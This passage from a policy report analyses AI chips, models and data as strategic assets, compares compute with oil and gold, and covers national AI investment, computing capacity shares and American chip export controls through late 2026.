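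### Scoring data, chips and models

Ding and Dafoe leave open whether "strategic" should describe a single technique, a system or a whole sector. This choice makes a large difference for AI, so the table applies their formula separately to data, chips and frontier models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are illustrative guesses and do not come from Ding and Dafoe.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic level |
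|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| AI chips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Frontier models | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Data scores fairly high on importance because every model needs it. It scores low on the other properties because its value depends so much on how it is used. According to CSET, newer methods may also reduce the need for large amounts of real-world data. Copies also cross borders easily, which lowers data's nationalization score.

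Chips score high on every property. Ding and Dafoe say that all three logics apply to them, and two countries cannot use the same chip at once. Frontier models are just as important, and companies and ministries that use them may create benefits for others. But rivals share in the gains, because a model's file is easy to copy and the methods behind it leak, as DeepSeek's release of an equivalent to OpenAI's o1 four months later suggests.

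Changing a single guess can change these strategic levels considerably. If a country could keep its best models and methods to itself for years, nationalization for models might rise from 0.4 to 0.8, doubling their strategic level to 0.50. If many countries learned to make good AI chips, the externality for chips might fall from 0.8 to 0.3, which would lower their strategic level to 0.22, below that of models. Which part of AI governments should worry about therefore depends on whether leads in AI last, which is disputed.

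### The case for the oil comparison

IAPS makes its case only for compute, the part of AI that looks most like oil. Its evidence that production is concentrated is strong. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chips, and TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which carry out the calculations. IAPS concludes that the production of leading AI chips is more concentrated than oil production, and that their supply is therefore easier to control.

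As evidence of scarcity, IAPS points out that Nvidia's flagship chip costs three times as much as the flagship of five years earlier, after inflation. This is weaker evidence than a similar rise in the price of oil would be, because a barrel of oil is much the same from year to year, while the newer chip does far more work than the older one. Buyers are therefore paying for a better product as well as a scarcer one. Changes in the rent for the same chip are a better test, and in 2026 they supported IAPS's claim.

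Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, defend the comparison on different grounds. They think oil is a better guide for American AI policy than nuclear weapons, from which scholars often draw lessons. Private companies dominate AI and chips, as they do oil, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. Oil and chips also share vulnerable supply chains, competition between states and a need for regulation. Russell and McGravey treat the CHIPS Act, an American law that subsidises chip factories, as a first step. They want the United States to keep its domestic market stable and recommend international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips. They also call for norms on the ethical use of AI and policies on the environmental damage from chipmaking.

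Their argument is about how to govern an industry, so it could be right even if compute and oil differ as goods. The proposal on raw materials seems the least useful part. CNAS traces the 2026 shortage to factory space, processed silicon and memory, and a body that shared out minerals would have done little to ease any of these shortages. The oil comparison also offers little guidance on accidents with very powerful systems, which the nuclear comparison at least brings to mind.

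The comparison can also help countries that buy AI rather than make it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that states' struggles to control their own oil help to show what a country can and cannot achieve by buying AI sovereignty as a product. Countries that owned oil fields still depended on foreign engineers, tankers and customers, just as a country that owns a data centre still depends on whoever supplies its next chips.

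### Copying, making and stretching

AI differs most from oil and gold in that it can be copied. ITIF objects to calling data the new oil because one user's use of data takes nothing from another's, and the same is true of models. A company that publishes a model gives it to every country at once, which no oil producer could do with an oil field. Users still need chips to run the model, which is one reason the comparison with oil has shifted from data to compute.

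Unlike oil, chips are manufactured. A reader of a newsletter by Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, objected that compute is "not discovered, but made", so nobody will ever find it under strategically important ground. Saudi Arabia has oil because of its geology, whereas Taiwan's position in chips comes from decades of investment and practice, which other countries can try to match. Higher prices can also lead manufacturers to make more chips without anyone having to find a new deposit. But chips still depend on materials that people have to find. Writing for the International Monetary Fund, van de Graaf (2025) stresses that AI relies on minerals from the ground as well as on electricity and cooling water.

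Unlike oil and gold, more chips can be manufactured, but this does little to help a government facing a shortage this year. According to CNAS, a new chip factory takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, because production needs rooms so clean that a speck of dust can ruin a chip. In November 2025 the head of TSMC said that demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could produce. Customers have already booked the whole output of TSMC's newest process through 2028. Over ten years the difference from oil and gold matters a great deal, because high prices and subsidies will have had time to create new suppliers.

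Better algorithms let a country do more with the same number of chips. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in late 2024, matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, thanks to more efficient algorithms and better Nvidia chips. More efficient engines also make oil go further, but they have never cut fuel use by nine-tenths in under two years. A rival without many chips can therefore match the previous year's best models at fairly low cost.

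IAPS answers that efficiency has not made compute less valuable, because when algorithms improve, developers train larger models and serve more users instead of buying fewer chips. CNAS reports the same pattern in 2026, with growth in demand exceeding the savings. This argument is convincing for companies at the frontier, but less so for a country that wants only good translation or medical software, because better algorithms let it meet that need with fewer chips.

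Writing for the Brookings Institution in January 2025, John Villasenor raised a bolder objection, that scarcity fosters innovation. He argues that American controls pushed Chinese companies to use compute efficiently, and that they will have both efficient algorithms and plenty of chips once China makes its own. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips, companies would sell off their chips and poorly equipped universities would lead the field, whereas the opposite is happening. This reply shows that more compute is useful now, but it does not fully answer Villasenor's point that habits learned during a shortage may help after it ends. Whether they do depends on how soon China can make competitive chips and whether American companies have learned the same methods by then.

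### What happens after a cut-off

Oil and chips differ most when a supplier stops selling. Ding and Dafoe call oil a "flow input", something a country uses up and must keep buying. If it loses its imports, it has only its reserves, and its trucks and ships stop when those run out. A country that can no longer buy AI chips can keep training and running models on the ones it has until they fail, so a chip embargo restricts growth without stopping current activity.

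A chip embargo harms a country by making it fall behind. CNAS says that production of AI computing power is growing more than threefold a year. If two countries start with equal computing power, and one loses access to new chips while the other triples its total each year, the embargoed country will have a third as much as the other after one year and a ninth as much after two. This is serious if only relative position counts, as with Kendall's navies. It is much less serious if AI works like a power grid, because the embargoed country can still do everything it could do before, and better algorithms will let it do more.

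Countries that rent their computing power are closer to oil importers, or worse off. A foreign cloud company can end access in a day, and the customer has no chips of its own and no equivalent of an oil reserve to fall back on. Two countries with the same access to AI in peacetime can therefore have very different access in a crisis.

Financial firms have tried to make compute a literal commodity. In May 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs the world's largest derivatives exchange, announced contracts that would let companies fix the future price of renting Nvidia chips. Its head, Terry Duffy, called compute "the new oil of the 21st century", though CME has a commercial interest in the comparison. CME planned to begin trading on 5 October, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that it would not have the regulator's approval in time. Srinivasan (2026) reported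 in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the regulator was still considering its approach at the end of October, after receiving more than 100 responses to a request for input.

A commodity market needs an agreed price for a standard product, and compute does not really have one yet. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two mid-October measures for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, or 29 percent more. Carmen Li, whose company supplies the prices for CME's contracts, told Semafor in *The future of AI is an AI futures market* that the closest comparisons are oil and electricity, because all three are essential, volatile and hard to store or transport. Electricity seems the better match, because unused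 chip time cannot be stored for later as oil can.

### Gold as a rush

The gold rush comparison is a claim about investors, and the spending planned for 2026 helps explain why people make it. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* describes a sharp fall in AI-related shares that autumn, as investors questioned whether heavily indebted data-centre companies could earn adequate returns. Computer-memory makers also invest when prices are high, but their factories take years to build and often open after demand has passed. CNAS notes that repeated busts have reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones.

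Wildeford's newsletter also cited the late 1990s, when companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre. New techniques then sent far more data through each cable, and much of the fibre went unused. A breakthrough in algorithms could likewise leave data centres idle. Investors would then probably have less to salvage than the fibre companies had, because unused cable loses little value while idle chips fall further behind newer ones every year. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips.

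None of this shows whether AI is decisive for national power. Governments that judge AI by share prices will change their minds too often. The gold-rush comparison is useful mainly as a warning about timing.

### Gold as a store of value: $1 billion over five years

Gold and AI chips differ as stores of value. Suppose one government puts $1 billion into gold, another puts $1 billion into AI chips, and each waits five years. At $3,720 an ounce, the price on 4 December 2026 (Hoffman, 2026, *Gold price trades near $3,720/oz after preliminary Consumer Sentiment rises to 55.7*), the first government gets about 8.4 tonnes of gold. Five years later, it still has the same 8.4 tonnes.

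The second government's chips will also still be there, if they have not broken down, but the world will have moved on. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2024 that the performance of AI hardware per dollar improves by around 30 percent a year, and CNAS still cited that rate in May 2026. If it continues, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power after one year and 1.3 × 1.3 times as much after two. The cost of replacing the original computing power after n years is therefore:

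replacement cost = $1 billion ÷ 1.3ⁿ

| Years after purchase | Gold, if its price stays the same | Cost of buying the same computing power new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 1 | $1,000 million | $769 million |
| 2 | $1,000 million | $592 million |
| 3 | $1,000 million | $455 million |
| 4 | $1,000 million | $350 million |
| 5 | $1,000 million | $269 million |

A buyer in the fifth year would have no reason to pay more than $269 million for the old chips, and would probably pay less, because newer ones usually use less electricity for the same work. The figure would be $402 million at a rate of 20 percent a year and $186 million at 40 percent. Data-centre companies often assume that a chip loses its value evenly over six years, which would leave $167 million after five.

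Unlike gold, however, the chips can earn money in the meantime. To match gold at a constant price, they must earn back the lost $731 million, or about $146 million a year, after paying for power, buildings and staff. A government might also count benefits that it does not sell, such as research or better public services. Buying chips can therefore make sense for a state that can use them from the first day, even though they are a poor store of value.

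Gold's price also fluctuates. Investing News Network's *Top 5 Gold News Stories of 2026* (2026) records a peak of $5,589 an ounce on 28 January and a low of $3,539 on 20 November. If a government had bought $1 billion of gold at the peak, its holding would have been worth about $633 million at the low. Gold had its steepest weekly fall in more than 40 years in March, when fighting between the United States and Iran shook markets. Hoffman (2026), in *Gold’s ‘disappointing year’ prompts UBS to cut year-end price forecast to $4,250/oz*, reports that Joni Teves, a strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, blamed higher interest rates for reducing demand for gold, which pays no income.

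### Why old chips became more expensive in 2026

The calculation for chips assumes that anyone can buy new ones at the market price. An old chip loses value because a newer one does the same work for less. If nobody can get the newer one, the owner of the old chip can charge more, as many owners did in 2026.

Rents had been falling before that. Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, from a company that sells data-centre services, reports that Amazon's cloud business cut its H100 prices by about 44 percent in June 2025 as supply caught up with demand. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from a firm that studies the chip industry, attributes the surge in demand for chips to popular new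 AI models and to AI companies with new money to spend.

By the autumn of 2026, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January and rents for the newer H200 had risen 160 percent. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Asianet Newsable reports these figures and adds that rents for every model in the sample were 9 to 143 percent higher than they would be if the chips lost value evenly over six years. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI and so stands to gain from good news about demand, but the data came from a separate price tracker. Gold lost 16.4 percent of its value between January and the start of December, according to onvista's *So kaufe ich jetzt Gold ins Depot* (2026), so used AI chips held their value better than gold for most of the year.

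This disproves the prediction for a particular year, but it doesn't make chips a store of value. A chip five years into a six-year life would normally rent for about 17 percent of its original rate. At the top of the range that Andreessen Horowitz found, it would rent for about 40 percent, which is far better than expected but still a heavy loss. The 2026 prices also reflect a shortage, which can end. The head of TSMC said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. The head of SK Hynix, which makes memory for AI chips, thought the shortage could last until 2030.

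Chip rental prices showed signs of easing by late November. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut the hourly price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 to between $10 and $12, according to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. It also offered about 50,000 H200 chips for early 2027 at around $5 an hour each, compared with $6.53 in recent transactions. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) notes that the Blackwell cuts applied only to short-term rentals of small clusters. It quotes analysts at New Street Research who saw no price collapse, since small customers were only getting rates closer to those of large ones. At $5 an hour, the H200 chips would still bring in about $2.2 billion a year if customers rented all of them continuously.

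In 2026, the price movements of compute looked more like those of oil than those of gold. As with oil, supply cannot respond quickly when demand jumps, so the price swings far more than the quantity. This happened even though chips lack some of the physical properties that make oil prices swing.

### Gold as a hoard

In the remaining sense, gold is a reserve that one country holds at another's expense. Central banks still build such reserves, and they bought 321 tonnes of gold in the third quarter of 2026, 42 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to World Gold Council figures in *Newmont Aktie & Co* (2026), an article on an investors' website. When CME set the launch date for its contracts, one of its executives compared compute to money, calling it "the currency of the AI age" (CME Group, 2026).

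The shortage gives some support to the idea of compute as a hoard. CNAS argues that every chip sold to China, even an older model, is one fewer for American companies and their allies, because old and new chips need the same factory capacity. In March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules held up sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia gave the factory capacity to newer chips that American companies had already ordered. CNAS favours tighter limits on sales to China, but this case does illustrate the trade-off it describes. The trade-off would weaken if factories caught up with demand, though governments might still object to a rival having more chips.

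Gold also suits a reserve because nobody needs to use it. It would score low on Ding and Dafoe's formula, since armies and factories need little of it and any country can buy it on an open market. Central banks want it because it lasts and other people will accept it. Compute helps a country only while the chips are running, which takes electricity, engineers and software. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 30 percent a year, a government that locked $1 billion of chips in a warehouse could buy nearly four times as much computing power for the same money five years later. To maintain a useful reserve of compute, it would need to start using the chips immediately and buy new ones every few years.

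## What countries spend: investment and computing capacity

AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, so a country that wants plenty of compute has to keep paying for it. Spending should therefore be better evidence of competition than speeches. But most of the large sums in the news come from companies, not governments, and some have been planned but not yet spent.

### Private and public money

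The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI research institute, compares private investment across countries. It covers deals such as venture capital rounds in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The report also counts public money for AI, but only in the United States and some European countries. The last column of the table gives one programme that each government has announced, and the year it did so.

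| | Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | Public money awarded or invested | A public programme announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | $20.4 billion in grants and contracts, 2013–24 | Genesis Mission, no budget set (2025) |
| China | $12.4 billion | $184 billion from state guidance funds, 2000–23 | $138 billion venture fund (2025) |
| EU | $15.0 billion | $2.1 billion in contracts | €200 billion to be "mobilised" (2025) |
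| Britain | $5.9 billion | $1.6 billion in contracts | £500 million fund (2026) |
| Japan | $1.1 billion | Not counted | ¥10 trillion, about $65 billion, for chips and AI by 2030 (2024) |
| South Korea | $1.8 billion | Not counted | ₩10.1 trillion, about $7 billion, in the proposed 2026 budget (2025) |
| India | $4.1 billion | Not counted | ₹104 billion, about $1.25 billion, over five years (2024) |

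The EU's investment and contract figures are Stanford HAI's totals for Europe minus Britain, so they may include some countries outside the EU.

Only the private column measures the same thing in every row. For American public money, Stanford HAI adds up what agencies have committed to pay. For Europe, it often has only the maximum value of a long contract, which may be far more than a ministry ends up spending, and it has no systematic data on grants. The Chinese figure is for guidance funds, which the state sets up both to invest in favoured industries and to earn a return, so the government may get its money back, unlike with a grant.

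Stanford HAI warns that private investment figures alone understate China's effort. If the guidance funds had spread their $184 billion evenly over 24 years, they would have added about $7.7 billion a year, and American investment in 2025 would have been 14 times China's instead of 23 times. If they had invested it all within ten years, the ratio would have been about nine. The United States is far ahead in both cases, even without counting its own public money.

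The private figures also count investment under the country of the company that receives it, not the investor's country. Japan comes last in the table, although the Japanese investment company SoftBank is a partner in Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and others to build American data centres. A few deals make up much of the American total. OpenAI's $40 billion fundraising in March 2025 was larger than private investment in China and Europe combined that whole year.

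American public spending on AI is much smaller, at about $5.9 billion in 2024. Most of it went to grants, mainly from the health department and the National Science Foundation. The Department of Defense accounted for most of the rest, with about $600 million in AI contracts and similar agreements. This is far below the $5 billion of military AI research that Scharre cites for 2020. The two figures probably differ because Stanford HAI counts awards that mention AI, whereas a missile programme can pay for AI research under an award that doesn't mention it. Classified work would not appear in Stanford HAI's data either.

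### What four American companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend far more on data centres and chips than these governments have awarded for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the companies' capital expenditure forecasts. The last column shows the cash they paid for property and equipment, as reported in a Turkish financial site's article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

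| | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Made in July | Made in October | Paid, January–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $175.7 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $132 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $175 billion | $170 billion | $106 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $83.1 billion |
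| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | $496.7 billion |

After first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the four companies' planned spending at about $725 billion, 77 percent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported. The total has barely changed since. In October Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its forecast by the same amount because suppliers delivered capacity late.

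The companies had paid about two-thirds of the total by the end of September, 93 percent more than they paid in the same months of 2025. Fitzgerald gives a higher total for the nine months, more than $515 billion, probably because some companies count long data-centre leases as capital expenditure before they pay the rent. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the companies planned to spend another $232 billion by the end of the year, which is plausible because they spent $207 billion in the third quarter.

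Some of this money has little to do with American AI. Amazon's total includes spending on warehouses and delivery. Other money goes abroad. In December 2025, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Amazon pledged more than $35 billion there by 2030 for AI and logistics. Together, these pledges are worth almost 13 times that year's private investment in Indian AI companies. An analyst could mistakenly count the same dollar twice, as American capital expenditure and as Indian investment.

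China's largest technology companies are also building data centres. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a commentary on a markets site, reports that Goldman Sachs expected Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance to spend about $102 billion in 2026, against $764 billion for the four American companies and Oracle. That is an American lead of about 7.5 to one, compared with 23 to one in private investment. A count of venture deals misses data centres that large companies build with their own revenue.

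Adding capital expenditure to private investment would count some money twice. For example, investors give money to OpenAI, OpenAI pays cloud companies for computing power, and the cloud companies use the income to build data centres.

### Taking a headline total apart

Stargate is a private project, though it can easily be mistaken for a government programme because OpenAI and its partners announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025. The widely reported $500 billion, which the partners planned to spend by 2029, was the top of a range that began at $100 billion. Even the full sum would be roughly $100 billion a year, less than Amazon alone paid for property and equipment in nine months of 2026.

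Government totals also need breaking down. China meant its $138 billion fund to draw in money from local governments and private investors over about 20 years, and to cover other advanced technologies as well as AI. That averages about $7 billion a year. About €150 billion of the €200 billion for AI that von der Leyen announced in Paris consisted of pledges from companies and investors. Japan's ¥10 trillion includes about ¥4 trillion in investments and loan guarantees, and a guarantee costs the government nothing unless the borrower defaults.

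Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Europe has announced over $23 billion for AI infrastructure, Saudi Arabia over $114 billion and the United States between $1.14 trillion and $2.28 trillion. It infers from the size of these sums that the major powers now see AI as a fundamental part of national power. It does not give the period the sums cover or separate public money from private.

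The totals also look more exact than they are. The Saudi and American totals equal €100 billion and €1–2 trillion converted at $1.14 to the euro, so they probably began as round guesses in euros. The European total is close to the €20 billion that von der Leyen set aside for very large AI data centres within her €200 billion. Using the €200 billion figure instead would make Europe's planned spending look about ten times as large.

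Comparing one type of funding over a single year is fairer. The table compares the totals with Stanford HAI's figures for private investment, with Britain included in Europe.

| | Vision of Humanity's total | Private investment in AI companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Over $23 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $114 billion | $2.0 billion |
| United States | $1,140–2,280 billion | $285.9 billion |
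| United States compared with Europe | 50 to 99 times as much | 14 times as much |
| Saudi Arabia compared with Europe | 5 times as much | One-tenth as much |

When only private investment is compared, the American lead over Europe shrinks to between a seventh and a quarter of its former size, and Saudi Arabia falls from far ahead of Europe to far behind. Private investment measures the same kind of spending in each place, though it doesn't capture all of a country's effort. It especially understates Saudi Arabia's, because the state pays for much of the work there.

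The inference about national power is weaker. American agencies awarded about $5.9 billion for AI in 2024, and at that rate would take almost 200 years to reach even $1.14 trillion. The American total must therefore be almost entirely private plans, which are evidence of what companies expect to earn. Vision of Humanity also states that the $9.3 billion invested in Chinese AI companies in 2024 includes government-backed funding, but that figure matches Stanford HAI's series, which excludes such funding.

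### Who has the computing capacity

The same amount of money buys different amounts of compute in different places, so Epoch AI tries to measure compute directly. Its older method listed large AI clusters, groups of linked chips that can work on one job. In May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing performance on the list was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the list, describes the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on the same data, puts the EU's share below 5 percent.

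The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's computing capacity. China publishes little about its clusters, so Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the list's figures for China as lower bounds.

Epoch AI's newer method uses customs records to track advanced AI chips. Manufacturers package nearly all of these chips in Taiwan, so the records show where most of them go next (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch AI then adds the chips that China makes itself. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, as of 27 October 2026, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU.

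The figures of 15 and 10 percent for China's share come from methods that measure different things, so they do not necessarily show a fall. The yearly results of the new method are a better guide to the trend. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has 18 percent of all chips, which is more than its share of computing power because its chips are weaker on average.

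Smuggling makes any estimate of China's computing capacity uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total compute.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that counting chips by location also does not show who uses them, because customers in other countries can rent many clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips made up roughly a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, when the American government moved to restrict such rentals. If the chips inside China are 10 percent of the world's total and make up the other four-fifths of its supply, Chinese companies use about 12.5 percent of the world's chips.

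Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts computing capacity a third way, by owner. From this data, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Companies therefore own most of what people call American capacity, and the American government would have to rent it or take it over to use it.

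Governments do own some clusters, alone or with companies. Stanford HAI counts 85 such clusters in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. These figures ignore size, so a small university cluster counts as much as a huge one. Still, they give a very different picture from the 72 percent, with Europe and Central Asia appearing roughly level with North America.

### Are states responding to each other?

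In a race between states, one government spends more because another has done so. Two countries whose spending rises at the same time may simply be responding to the same invention, as both would have done after ChatGPT. A test must therefore separate a rival's influence from the prospect of profit, for example with an equation like this:

change in A's spending = a + b × (earlier change in B's spending) + c × (change in the profit A expects)

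Here *a* is the growth that would happen anyway. If *b* is clearly above zero, A is responding to B, and swapping the countries tests whether B is responding to A. Any estimate of *b* would be rough, because there are few years of reliable data and chip restrictions limit what China can buy. Particular episodes can still make one explanation more likely than the other.

American public spending on AI grew by about 20 percent in 2024, to nearly five times its 2020 level. That growth rate is twice Wallace's threshold for an arms race, but his test concerns military budgets, and much of this money went to medical and scientific research. The growth shows that American agencies became more interested in AI, which might have happened even without competition from China.

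The events of early 2025 fit the idea of a race better. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate on 21 January. Six days later, DeepSeek's app topped the free downloads on Apple's US App Store. Von der Leyen announced her €200 billion on 11 February, and China announced its $138 billion fund on 6 March. A European or Chinese official could easily have seen Stargate as a reason to announce a large investment.

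Much of this timing reflects scheduled events, however. Stargate came the day after Trump's inauguration, von der Leyen spoke at a summit that France had planned long before, and China announced its fund during the annual session of its parliament. China had also used guidance funds for more than two decades, and they had invested $912 billion across all industries by 2023. Six weeks is very little time to design a 20-year fund from scratch. Rivalry may have affected the size of the announcements more than the decision to spend.

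The profit motive explains the difference between the American and Chinese totals fairly well. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese technology giants have about 13 percent as much capital expenditure as their American counterparts, and China has received about 14 percent as much compute as the United States. Spending is thus roughly in line with revenue in both countries. If China were racing whatever the cost, it would probably spend much more than its companies' revenue could justify.

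This comparison is only suggestive, because American export controls limit how many good chips Chinese companies can buy, and the companies might spend more without those limits. A shortage of chips may also be one reason they earn so little. The evidence is consistent with a Chinese government that wants to race but cannot get the equipment.

Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. If governments were directing a race to AGI, one would expect most of it to go to the laboratories closest to building AGI. Companies also buy AI chips for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, whatever foreign governments do.

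Profit explains the latest American spending less easily. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that five companies spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their businesses brought in. Only Microsoft brought in enough to pay for its own investment. The combined market value of the four largest companies fell by almost $900 billion after they published their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua.

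But a company can spend more than it earns for years in the hope of later profits, and customer demand gives these companies some reason for that hope. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 percent in a year, and none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets. The companies making these investments may also fear losing customers to each other. Even without a foreign rival, a technology race between Google and Microsoft would produce much the same spending as one between the United States and China.

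A fall in spending would distinguish between these explanations better than the boom has. In a Bank of America survey in November 2026, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. If investors force such a cut and the US government accepts it, that would support the profit explanation. If the government instead pays to keep the data centres growing and justifies the cost by pointing to China's spending, the case that states are racing each other would be much stronger.

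## What chip export controls show about cutting off supply

American limits on chip sales to China are the closest thing to a test of whether a state can withhold AI's inputs as it could withhold oil. The test is messy because Washington has rewritten the rules almost every year and Chinese companies have found ways around each version. China has therefore never faced a complete cut-off.

### Why the United States can refuse to sell

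TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply to them. The American rules therefore also cover foreign products that depend on American technology. TSMC uses American machines and software in its factories, so it must consider what the Commerce Department allows before making advanced chips for a Chinese customer.

Chinese chipmakers cannot easily replace TSMC either. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government has withheld permission. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Without them, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has to use older machines and print some layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

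AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a generation of this memory that the South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

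No single government controls the whole chip supply chain. In 2023 the United States had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to limit their own sales of chipmaking machines, because Dutch and Japanese companies could otherwise have taken the orders that American firms had to refuse.

### Tightening, loosening and tightening again

In October 2022 the Commerce Department in effect banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, along with many of the machines for making them. The ban applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. A year later the department stopped using connection speed as a criterion, so the ban covered the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip, for Chinese customers.

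President Biden's last major rule on chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have capped sales to most of the world, including the Gulf states. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, by Becher, recounts that the administration also halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

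Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Commerce Department set in January 2026 for exporting H200 chips to China. Exports could not reduce the supply available to American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for US use. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, which faced a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country. These terms let China buy chips as long as American customers came first, whereas an embargo is meant to leave the buyer without supplies.

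Few chips reached China in the first six months. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

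A day earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a new rule extending the controls from selling chips to renting them out, its largest change since 2022. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said the rule would stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses the listed chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

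The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same raw performance, so a provider would need a licence to rent even half of such a cluster to a Chinese company.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Days later Nvidia told Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that it would not deliver advanced chips, according to Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026), citing the Financial Times. It was unclear whether this was a pause while Nvidia worked out how to comply. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

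### China turns chips away and withholds minerals

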